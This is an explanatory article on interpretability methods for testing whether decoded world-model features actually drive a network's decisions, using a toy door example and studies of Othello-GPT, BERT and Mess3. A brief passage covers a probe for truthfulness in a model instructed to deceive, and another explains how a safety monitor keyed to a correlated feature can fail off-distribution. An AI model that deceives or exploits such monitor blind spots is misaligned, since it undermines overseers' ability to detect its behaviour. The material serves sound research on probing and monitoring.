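# Which Parts of a Learned World Model Drive an Agent's Decisions

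## What it means for an agent to represent something and to use it

In machine learning, an agent is a system that receives observations of its surroundings and responds with actions. A program that plays a board game is an agent, and so is a language model that operates a web browser. An agent's policy is the function that maps what it has observed to its next action. In most modern agents, a neural network computes the policy. Each observation passes through a series of layers. Every layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer gives a score for each possible action. The numbers computed between the observation and the scores are the network's activations. Training adjusts the network until its actions perform well, without directly specifying what the activations should be.

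Some of these activations carry recognizable information about the world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its camera takes in a whole living room, while somewhere inside the network a much smaller set of numbers gives the robot's position on a floor plan. The information inside an agent about the state of its environment, and about how that state changes, is its world model. (Formal definitions vary: Li and colleagues cover only the present state, while Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, also requires reliable prediction.)

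A world model can be explicit or implicit. An explicit model is a separate module that engineers train to predict what the environment will do next, so they know where it is. An implicit model is a by-product of training a network to choose good actions or to predict the next word, and researchers have to search the network for it.

A network may hold information that none of its later computation uses, so finding a representation does not establish what it does. Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the activations at some layer are divided into two parts. The first part contains the world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the second. If a robot's floor plan were stored in the first part, removing it would not change how the robot drives.

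A feature is a property of the environment, the agent's plan or its situation that can be read from the agent's activations, usually along one direction (a weighted combination of activations) or a small group of directions. A feature is decodable (the agent represents it) if a separate, simple model can predict it from the activations. It is decision-relevant (the agent uses it) if changing only its internal value changes the agent's action in the way the feature's meaning implies.

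### A locked door

Suppose an agent walks through a building and chooses at each door whether to use its key. Its network stores two numbers about the door ahead. The first, h1, is 1 if the door is locked and 0 if it is not. The second, h2, holds the door's color, 1 for red and 0 for blue. The agent uses its key whenever

4·h1 − 2 > 0.

At a locked door the left side is 2, and at an unlocked door it is −2. Color does not enter into it.

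Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* draws on the philosophy of cognitive science for three criteria that a pattern of activations should meet to count as representing a property. The pattern should carry information about the property, the system should use that information for its task, and it should be possible for the pattern to be wrong. The number h1 does well on all three. If a stiff but unlocked door sets h1 to 1, the agent will put its key into a door that is already unlocked, and the false value explains the mistake. A false value in h2 would not explain any mistake, because h2 does not affect what the agent does.

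All this is obvious from the formula. For a real network, researchers have only a very large number of weights, so they have to find out by experiment which of its features resemble h1 and which resemble h2.

### What a probe shows

The oldest tool for this is the probe, a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a feature from the activations of a frozen network. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations h, label each input with the true value of the feature, and fit a prediction of the form g(W·h + b), where W and b are the probe's weights and g converts the result into a label or a number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends keeping the probe simple, since a flexible one can compute the feature on its own or fit noise. The survey also describes checking a probe by training the same kind of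 probe on random labels and seeing how much worse it does.

A probe on h2 predicts color perfectly and passes that check. This shows that color is present in the activations, but not whether it affects the action. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that removed grammatical properties from a language model's activations. Removing a property that probes predicted well did not always hurt the model's performance much.

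### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

The obvious next step is to remove the feature by ablation, which replaces the contribution of a component or a direction with another value and lets the rest of the network run as before. The replacement is usually one of three values. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's value on another input, drawn at random.

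None of these makes any difference when applied to h2. Applied to h1, in a building where half the doors are locked, they all do damage, but different damage:

- Zero ablation gives a score of −2 everywhere, so the agent never uses its key.
- Mean ablation sets h1 to 0.5 and the score to 0, with the same result. Had 60 percent of the doors been locked, the mean would have been 0.6, the score 0.4, and the agent would have used its key at every door.
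- Resample ablation makes the action a coin toss.

All of the replacements show that h1 is necessary, because without it the agent no longer acts correctly, but how it goes wrong depends on the replacement. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects that explain this. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, either because it makes the input look like some other input or because it clashes with what the rest of the network has computed. In the door example, 0 means "unlocked" rather than "no information", and 0.5 is a value that h1 never takes at any door.

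Spoofing can cause most of the harm that an ablation measures. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to name the person who receives something. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. For the median component, that minimum was 11.1 percent of the harm from zero ablation, 17.7 percent from resampling and 33.0 percent from mean ablation. A large effect from zeroing a component is therefore weaker evidence of the component's importance than it appears.

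Researchers can also ablate a direction in the activations instead of a component. In amnesic probing, they train a probe for a feature, take its weight vector w, and remove the part of the activation vector h that lies along w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Then they check whether behavior changes.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones it produced on another input. Researchers save activations from a run on one input, copy them into a run on a second, and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and ask for a landmark's location, and only the landmark differs. If a patch moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, it therefore included activations that deal with the landmark. Activation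 patching is also called an interchange intervention, and causal abstraction, a way of testing a complete causal model against a network, relies on it.

The direction of copying determines what the test shows. Suppose the door is locked in the clean run, where the agent uses its key, and unlocked in the corrupted run. Copying h1 = 0 from the corrupted run into the clean run makes the agent put its key away. This is called noising, and it tests whether the activation is necessary for the behavior. Copying h1 = 1 from the clean run into the corrupted run makes the agent try its key on the unlocked door. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behavior when the rest of the network is working normally. Copying h2 has no effect in either direction.

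In real networks, the results of probing and activation patching can conflict in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image network to count black shapes on a grid. The network has separate activations for each patch of the image, plus a summary token from which it computes its answer. In the final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape gave the total count with more than 90 percent accuracy, yet swapping that patch's activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the same probe did much worse, but copying a shape's activations from a two-shape image onto the same shape in a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the summary token collects information in the middle layers and stops before the end. The network is small and the images are artificial, but the result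 shows that probe accuracy can fail even as a rough measure of use, because the probe was more accurate in the layers where swapping activations had no effect.

### Steering, and where directions come from

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. At an unlocked door, any push of more than 0.5 along h1 makes the agent use its key. A related method sets an activation to a fixed value. Li and colleagues cite the example of a network trained to continue Amazon reviews, in which one neuron followed the sentiment of the text. The network wrote negative continuations when the neuron was fixed at zero and positive ones when it was fixed at one.

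Steering shows that a push along some direction is enough to change the action, but not that the network ever makes that push on its own. Suppose the door rule included a small color term, h2, making it 4·h1 + 0.1·h2 − 2. At real doors, where h2 is 0 or 1, this term never changes the outcome. But if a researcher adds 25 to h2, the agent uses its key everywhere. From that experiment alone, the researcher could wrongly conclude that color controls when the agent uses its key.

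All these methods need a direction to work on, but the directions in real activations are not labeled in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions match recognizable features, which makes them candidates for ablation, patching or steering, but the training does not guarantee that the original network uses them.

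Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used an SAE to decompose a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B. The model had to answer "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They ranked the SAE's directions twice, once by how closely each aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two top-100 lists shared 12 directions. Ablating shared directions flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating the same number of directions that were only on the probe's list flipped 6 percent, and ablating random ones flipped 1 percent. The shared directions were expected to have a larger effect because they were chosen partly for sensitivity. But the 6 percent figure means that most of what this probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer.

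### When two features go together

So far color and lock status have varied independently. Now suppose that 95 percent of doors in the training building are red if locked and blue if not. A color probe given only h1 will be right 95 percent of the time. A researcher might then conclude that h1 encodes color, ablate it, see the agent fail at locked doors, and infer that the agent relies on color. The probe and the ablation both worked as they should, but the researcher mislabeled h1, which encodes lock status.

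A better probe does not remove the problem. For example, a probe that predicts "red" when h1 + 2·h2 is greater than 1.5 is right about every door in the building, including the exceptions, but a third of its weight is on lock status. Amnesic probing along its direction, w = (1, 2), moves a locked red door from (1, 1) to (0.4, −0.2). The agent's score falls to −0.4, so it does not use its key. A locked blue door moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.4), which gives a score of 1.2, so the agent uses its key. The ablation itself has caused the agent to treat red and blue doors differently.

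*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that even a standard linear probe can put weight on features of the main task when the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This can happen if the task features also separate the examples closest to the probe's boundary. In the paper's experiments, removing the concept destroyed more task information as the correlation between concept and task grew, until the classifier was guessing. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) identifies two kinds of failure, incomplete removal, which leaves some of the feature behind, and unselective removal, which damages other features.

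A well-chosen patch works better here. Suppose a researcher copies h1 between a run with a locked red door and a run with a locked blue one. h1 is 1 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing, and the claim that h1 carries color to the action fails. But locked blue doors are rare, and a researcher who samples doors at random may see hardly any.

### When one feature is stored twice

The opposite mistake is to miss a feature that the agent does use. Give the network a third number, h3, that always equals h1, and let the rule be

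4·max(h1, h3) − 2 > 0.

Setting h1 to zero at a locked door leaves h3 at 1, so the score stays at 2 and the agent uses its key as before. Setting only h3 to zero has the same result. Each test on its own suggests that the agent doesn't use lock status, even though it bases its decision on nothing else. Only setting both to zero reveals that the agent depends on lock status.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, compares this to two children whose rocks hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Mueller recommends ablating sets of components together, and also setting normally inactive components to high values. Denoising does the latter. Copying h1 = 1 into the run at an unlocked door raises the maximum to 1, and the agent reaches for its key. But denoising can miss components too. If the rule took the minimum of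 h1 and h3 instead, restoring one of them would do nothing, while corrupting either would stop the agent. Heimersheim and Nanda give this as their reason for not treating noising and denoising as mirror images.

Perfect duplicates may be uncommon in practice. As of 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model where several components were each sufficient at the same time, and noted that contributions usually add up, so each one can still be detected. There is better evidence for backups, such as attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that take over when researchers disable another head. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so an ablation would show only the remaining 30 percent and make the disabled head look much less important than it is. Finding no effect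 from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the agent doesn't use it, unless researchers have also looked for substitutes.

### When color and lock status come apart

In the training building, the agent would act the same way at 95 out of 100 doors whether it relied on lock status or color.

| Door | Share of training doors | If lock status drives the action | If color drives the action |
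|---|---|---|---|
| Locked, red | 47.5% | uses key | uses key |
| Unlocked, blue | 47.5% | no key | no key |
| Locked, blue | 2.5% | uses key | no key |
| Unlocked, red | 2.5% | no key | uses key |

In a building where the doors are painted at random, the color hypothesis correctly predicts the agent's behavior at about half of them. If the paint scheme is reversed, it is wrong at every door. The researcher who zeroed h1 in the network with a duplicate, and concluded that lock status was unused, would predict no better, because color is then the best remaining predictor. The duplicate also affects what the agent does. If poor light makes h1 read 0 at a locked door while h3 still reads 1, an agent with both will open the door, but an agent with only h1 will not.

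This is why it matters which features an agent uses. Researchers study activations largely to predict what a system will do off-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from its training data. A feature that only accompanies the cause of an action predicts the action only while the correlation lasts. A safety monitor that used h2 to detect key use would do very well in every test in the first building, but it could fail in a building where h2 and key use were no longer correlated.

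*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a real correlation that did not hold for a new kind of sentence. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and the probes were highly accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". None of the training statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after they trained the probes on some negated sentences. The probes had picked up something that coincided with truth only in affirmative sentences.

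Interventions can have a milder form of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result supports conclusions only about the set of inputs used to obtain it. A network could follow 4·h1 − 2 at every wooden door and some other rule at glass ones, and patching between wooden doors would not reveal this.

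## Othello-GPT: testing whether a decoded board is used

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A square can change hands many times in one game, so working out who holds each square from a list of moves requires replaying them.

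In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network trained only on lists of moves would form an internal representation of the board. Their network, Othello-GPT, is a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with eight layers. It receives the moves so far, such as "D3, E3", and gives a score to each of the 60 squares where a player can ever move. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training included no statement of the rules, no description of the board or of which squares were neighbors, and no reward for winning.

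After training, the network's top choice was illegal in 0.01 percent of positions from new games, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorized games cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues trained probes for each square to predict from the model's activations whether it was black, white or empty. They did the same for an untrained copy of the model with random weights and for a copy trained on championship games between human experts. The table gives the share of squares the probes got wrong, from the best layer to the worst.

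| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 percent of the time. Probes on the untrained network do much better, because even random weights preserve some record of the earlier moves, so the untrained network is the fairer comparison. Linear probes were barely more accurate on the trained network than on the untrained one, while nonlinear probes, which had one extra layer, were much more accurate. If the extra layer let the probes work out the board from a record of the moves, they should have done well on the untrained network too.

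### Changing one disc

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it.

1. They ran the network on a partial game and read the board with the nonlinear probes. Suppose E6 held a white disc.
2. They chose a new value for that one square, black, and kept the rest of the board as it was.
3. They changed the activations x at the latest move by gradient descent, repeating x ← x − α·∂L/∂x. Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α is the step size. The weights of the network and the probe stayed fixed.
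4. They let the next layer run. It also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still fit the old board, so it can partly undo the edit. They therefore edited again after each later layer. Editing five layers, starting from the fourth, worked best.
5. They took the network's N highest-scoring moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

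In 1,000 test cases, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. After the edit, they averaged 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no sequence of legal moves could reach the altered board, and the edit reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network's predictions therefore largely followed the rules even on boards outside its training distribution. The input was still an ordinary game, so the test shows how later layers respond to an unfamiliar board, but not whether the network would compute the right board from unfamiliar moves.

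Li, Viégas and Wattenberg compare Othello-GPT's activations to scratch paper, where several layers write the board state while other computations are already using it. The board may be readable from a single layer, but controlling it can require editing several.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had performed poorly because of their labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same network reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with at most about 75 percent when the labels were black, white and empty.

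The labels matter so much because a linear probe can't multiply two numbers stored in the network. Let s be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let p be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's color is then s·p, with 1 for black. No weighted sum of s and p equals their product, so a linear probe can't recover color even from a network that stores both perfectly. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be wrong about 23.5 percent of the time, which is close to the linear probes' error rate.

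High accuracy could still be misleading if most squares were easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever changed color. The linear "mine/yours" probe closed 92 percent of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and a perfect score, so the activations reflect captures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them, though this is evidence about what the models represent rather than what they use.

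A linear representation can be edited by adding or subtracting directions in the activations. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that square at every layer, with no gradient descent. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, and undid captures by subtracting a "flipped" direction, which marks discs that have just changed color.

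| Edit | Source | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color, by gradient descent | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, on unreachable boards | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's color, by adding a vector | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, after move 30 | Nanda and colleagues | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |
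| Undo a capture | Nanda and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Each edit had to produce the right set of legal moves for a particular altered board, and it nearly always did. The edits are therefore unlikely to have worked only through a connection that normally makes no difference, like the small color term in the door example. This is good evidence that the decoded board is decision-relevant.

The network may use more than the decoded board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the full set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, each empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't need the full board might do well. Yet editing the network's board representation late in the game still changed its predictions correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one circuit for the task, or that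 it makes a rough guess early and refines it with the board.

### A board that the network does not use

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks with one to eight layers. For each network, they took a position and two possible next moves, A and B. They ran the network on B, edited the activations after one layer so that a linear probe decoded the board after A, and checked whether the network's move scores then resembled those it gives after A.

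In the one-layer network, the edit did not have this effect. A probe decoded the board about as accurately from this network as from the first layer of the eight-layer one, where it was right about 90.8 percent of squares. Even the smallest network made legal moves about 95 percent of the time, but its moves did not depend on the board the probe decoded. In a four-layer network with only one attention head per layer, the edits worked much as they did in the eight-layer network.

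The eight-layer network also had unused copies of the board. Edits worked best in its middle layers and early in the game, and they had no effect in the last two layers, where the probe was 99.5 percent accurate. These copies probably go unused because they appear too late. Checking whether a move is legal takes further computation because legality depends on combinations of squares. In a one-layer network, only a linear step that turns activations into scores follows the layer, so a board that first appears in the layer's output is of little use. Hazineh and colleagues similarly propose that the larger network finishes its board in the middle layers and then uses that version.

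These negative results are less certain than the positive ones. They are averages over 50 games, and Nanda and colleagues found that editing too few layers can fail even in a network that uses its board, perhaps because later layers undo the edit. If the one-layer network does not use its board, one would expect it to do worse than deeper networks on unfamiliar kinds of games, but Hazineh and colleagues did not test this.

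### One algorithm or many local rules

A network can use its board without having a simple procedure for computing it. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found signs that Othello-GPT relies on many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. Under one rule, if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. The rule ignores the colors on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the errors. They also found hundreds of neurons that respond to the lines of discs that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network has no single compact algorithm, though they could not rule one out.

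In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then zeroed the neurons assigned to one pattern of discs. Outside the center of the board, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons matter for the patterns assigned to them, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases, so something else must also support it.

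Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, tried the reverse of removing a rule's neurons. Maar kept only the neurons whose capture rules applied to the current move and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the rules fully explained how discs change color, the right discs should still have changed. The result was no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where the experiment left many neurons unchanged. Maar calls this mild evidence against the local-rules account, because the experiment covered only one kind of rule and the code may have contained a bug.

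Other readers of Lin and colleagues' post questioned whether the network could have used a neater algorithm. Replaying a game can take up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It also cannot feed the board it computed at one move back into its early layers at the next move. An ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local checks if it ran them all at once instead of in a loop.

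This seems right, and it means the local-rules findings don't conflict with the editing experiments. The findings describe how the network computes its board, and the experiments test whether it then uses that board. The rules matter more for predicting the network's errors. A set of shortcuts that corrects itself on typical games may fail on unusual ones, and Lin and colleagues suggest looking there for the network's rare illegal moves.

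### Does the board carry over to new tasks?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello networks without looking at their activations. They took networks that already predicted legal moves and trained them further on 100 short openings, each arbitrarily labeled 0 or 1. Openings that reached the same board through different move orders always had the same label. They repeated the training with 100 different sets of labels, then looked at the networks' answers on other openings. A network that extrapolates from the board should give matching answers for openings that share a board, but not consistently for openings that don't.

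On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not improved the first score and had lowered the second. The transformer that had learned Othello tended to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. It scored 0.46 for telling those boards apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves.

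This is consistent with the editing results because the two tests measure different things. The edits show that the board affects the next move in the network as trained. Vafa and colleagues' test changes the weights and shows how the network generalizes from very few examples. Predicting arbitrary labels is also an unusual task, since the labels have nothing to do with individual squares. When the new task was to say whether black or white had more discs, the network trained on Othello was 95.6 percent accurate, against 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights. So the network could use information about the discs to learn a new task, but it did not generalize as if two games with the same board were equivalent.

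### Unfamiliar games and conflicting rules

The training data also affect how reliable the learned board is. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study, also led by Vafa, of the network trained on championship games. That network accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems, but unlike the championship network, it had been trained on random legal moves.

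The network trained on random games becomes less reliable as a game goes on, even when the game is random. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1 percent by move 58. They could tell legal from illegal moves by applying linear probes to its activations, but they left testing whether the directions the probes found affect its choices to future work.

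In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change color, so the same opening can be legal in both the variant and the standard game but lead to different boards. Steering with directions from the standard game's probes worked nearly as well on the variant as steering with the variant's own, so the network did not keep two separate boards. A small circuit in layers 4 and 5 determined which rules the network applied where the games differ, so an average over ordinary positions would have made the circuit look unimportant. Ablating it lowered the total probability of legal moves only from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability of moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

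In another variant, trapped discs disappear. At most about one in 20 million training games of this variant would be expected to stay legal under both sets of rules for more than 12 moves. On these off-distribution sequences, a probe for the variant's board was only 67 percent accurate, although it worked well on typical games of the variant. The probe for the standard board was 99 percent accurate on the same sequences. Steering at layer 2 raised the variant probe's accuracy to 77 percent and shifted the network toward the variant's moves. Steering at layer 5, which had switched between rules in the first pair of games, had essentially no effect.

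## Belief states and birth years: accurate probes on unused directions

Othello-GPT's last two layers hold an accurate copy of the board that has no effect on its moves, probably because it appears too late. Even when a network does use a feature at a given layer, an accurate probe may read that feature from a direction the network doesn't use.

Researchers have two standard checks on probes. Control tasks test whether a probe decodes information already in the activations or learns the task itself. Amnesic probing removes the probed feature and tests whether the network can still do its task.

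### Checking a probe with random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can label most of them correctly by identifying the word and applying a memorized label.

To measure how much a probe can memorize, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 parts of speech, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. They then trained an identical probe to predict these labels. ELMo was trained before the random labels existed, so the probe must have learned them itself. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

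A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.1 points on the real labels and cut it to 80.6 percent on the random ones. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognize individual words.

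*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is only to memorize each word's label. A control of this kind detects only the shortcut it was built around, and later researchers have built controls around other shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed. Patching is more likely to succeed with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score above chance by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes score higher than this control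 by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

### Removing a property from BERT

Amnesic probing tests use directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Because a property may lie along many directions, they used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

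1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove the directions it uses from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer. In this version of the test, the word to predict was visible in the input, and BERT got 94 percent right before they removed any directions.

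| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
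| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59 percent of the time, but removing this information did not hurt BERT. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085, though six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

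Removing part-of-speech information led BERT to predict words of the wrong part of speech. In a version of the test that hid the word, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after it.

The result for phrases applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers, its predictions got somewhat worse. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and still encode them in later ones, where it no longer uses them.

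### What erasure damages

The first row of the table is hard to interpret because INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to erase grammatical relations, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues gave the correct grammatical relations back to the model and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered only to 73.8 percent, so the removal must have destroyed other information too.

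More precise methods give a much smaller estimate. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) derives a formula that removes everything a linear probe could read about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. Mean projection, a simpler method, removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all the others. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the BERT experiment with INLP, mean projection and LEACE. INLP removed 779 directions for grammatical relations, after which BERT got 8.7 percent of words right, but removing 779 random directions lowered accuracy even further, to 4.7 percent. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 41 directions each and left accuracy at 79.5 and 86.8 percent respectively, while their random controls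 stayed near 94 percent. The apparent drop in accuracy from removing grammatical relations shrank from 85 points to between 7 and 15, so BERT still seems to use them, but much less than the INLP result implied.

### What erasure misses

Removing too little causes the opposite error. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examined the common shortcut of deleting only the direction a probe found. In one task, parity, a small network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percent on this task and on a second one about reordering objects, so the networks seemed not to use the information the probe had decoded.

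But the information was still there. In one network, a probe was 98.7 percent accurate before the deletion, and a new probe trained on the altered activations was 98.8 percent accurate. As with the duplicated lock status in the door example, one copy was deleted and the other was intact. Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. This eliminated between 78 and 98 percent of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while random removals eliminated at most 3.9 percent. In one training run of the tenth combination, a new probe was close to chance but the network still solved the task. It may have stored parity in a form that linear probes can't detect.

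Erasure also assumes that a feature can be absent. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to medical symptoms, which a patient may not have. It leaves out gender and occupation because they have no natural "none" value for erasure to produce. Grammatical number presents the same problem, since every English noun is singular or plural. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* compares erasing a noun's number with switching it, using the same kind of linear classifiers for both. Independent probes then measured how completely each edit had worked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching scored 1.00 and erasing 0.33. Erasing may have scored low partly because the probes had never been given a noun without a number.

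Changing a feature to another real value is therefore often better. If researchers know what the new output should be, they can check whether the output changes to match.

### Two tests with known answers

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process simple enough that the right output can be calculated exactly. Mess3 is always in one of three hidden states. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two states, each with probability 0.05. Then it emits the symbol A, B or C. Each state has its own symbol, which it emits with probability 0.85, and it emits each of the other two with probability 0.075.

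The transformer sees only the symbols. To predict the next one as well as possible, it needs a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far. After a single A, the belief is 0.85 for state A and 0.075 for each of the others. For any belief b in state A, the chance that the next symbol is A works out to

0.114 + 0.659·b,

which is 67 percent here. Shai and colleagues showed that a linear probe could read the belief from the network's activations almost perfectly, but they did not test whether the network used the directions the probe found.

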